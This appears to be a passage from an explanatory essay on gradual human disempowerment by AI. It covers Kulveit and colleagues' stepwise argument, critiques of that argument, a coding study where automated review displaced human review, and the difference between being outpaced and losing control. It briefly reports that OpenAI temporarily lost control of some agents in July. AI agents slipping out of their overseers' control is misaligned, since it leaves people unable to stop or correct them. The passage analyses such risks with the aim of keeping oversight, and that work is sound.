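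3. Competition pushes organisations to use the substitute, even when their leaders would prefer to keep people.
4. Organisations that need people less have less reason to respond to what they want.
5. Losses in one area lead to losses in others. People with less income have less political influence, for example, and then find it harder to protect their income.
6. Eventually, people can no longer reverse the process.

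Kulveit and colleagues think that current trends and incentives could be enough to cause this outcome, without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a hostile machine. They think preventing it would take international coordination, regulation and much new research. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a version of this path, in which AI displaces people from jobs until they can't afford basic needs. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

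Step 4 has some support from history. Many political scientists think governments financed by oil are less accountable than those financed by taxes, because they need less from their citizens. But people can keep influence without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers and soldiers who the state still needs and who expect to grow old themselves. No society has yet tested whether the vote would protect people if the state needed hardly anyone.

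*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this and similar scenarios, which share the assumption that technological progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption needs a defence, because AI depends on chip factories, power stations, investors and public order. If millions of people lost their incomes, governments might restrict AI, or the companies that buy it might run out of customers. The process could then stall before it became irreversible, but it might continue if AI had already taken over enough of the supply chain and could sell to other machines.

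The coding studies partly support both sides. An elasticity of 0.25 means that people are still hard to replace in software, so step 2 is far from complete. But at the company in He and colleagues' study, automated review overtook human review in only a few months. Nobody forced the company to allow this, but its managers had a target that counted merged code whether or not a person had read it, which is close to the pressure described in step 3.

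### Being outpaced and losing control

An institution can be outpaced without losing control. It loses control when it can no longer stop the machines, correct them or do without them, and that can happen even if it isn't outpaced. Stock exchanges have been far slower than trading programs for many years, but they can still halt trading and cancel trades. A benefits office might decide claims at the same speed as ever, with an official signing each one, and still lose control if none of the officials understood the AI system's recommendations or could handle a claim without it.

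In July, OpenAI was outpaced and temporarily lost control of some of its agents, but in September it could still stop training its most capable models because the training could wait. A hospital that had replaced most of its clerks with agents couldn't pause them for two weeks while engineers looked for flaws, because patients would keep arriving. It could protect itself by keeping enough trained staff to run essential services by hand, and by occasionally practising with the agents switched off. These precautions would cost money every year and look wasteful until the hospital needed them, so a competitor that skipped them would have lower costs.
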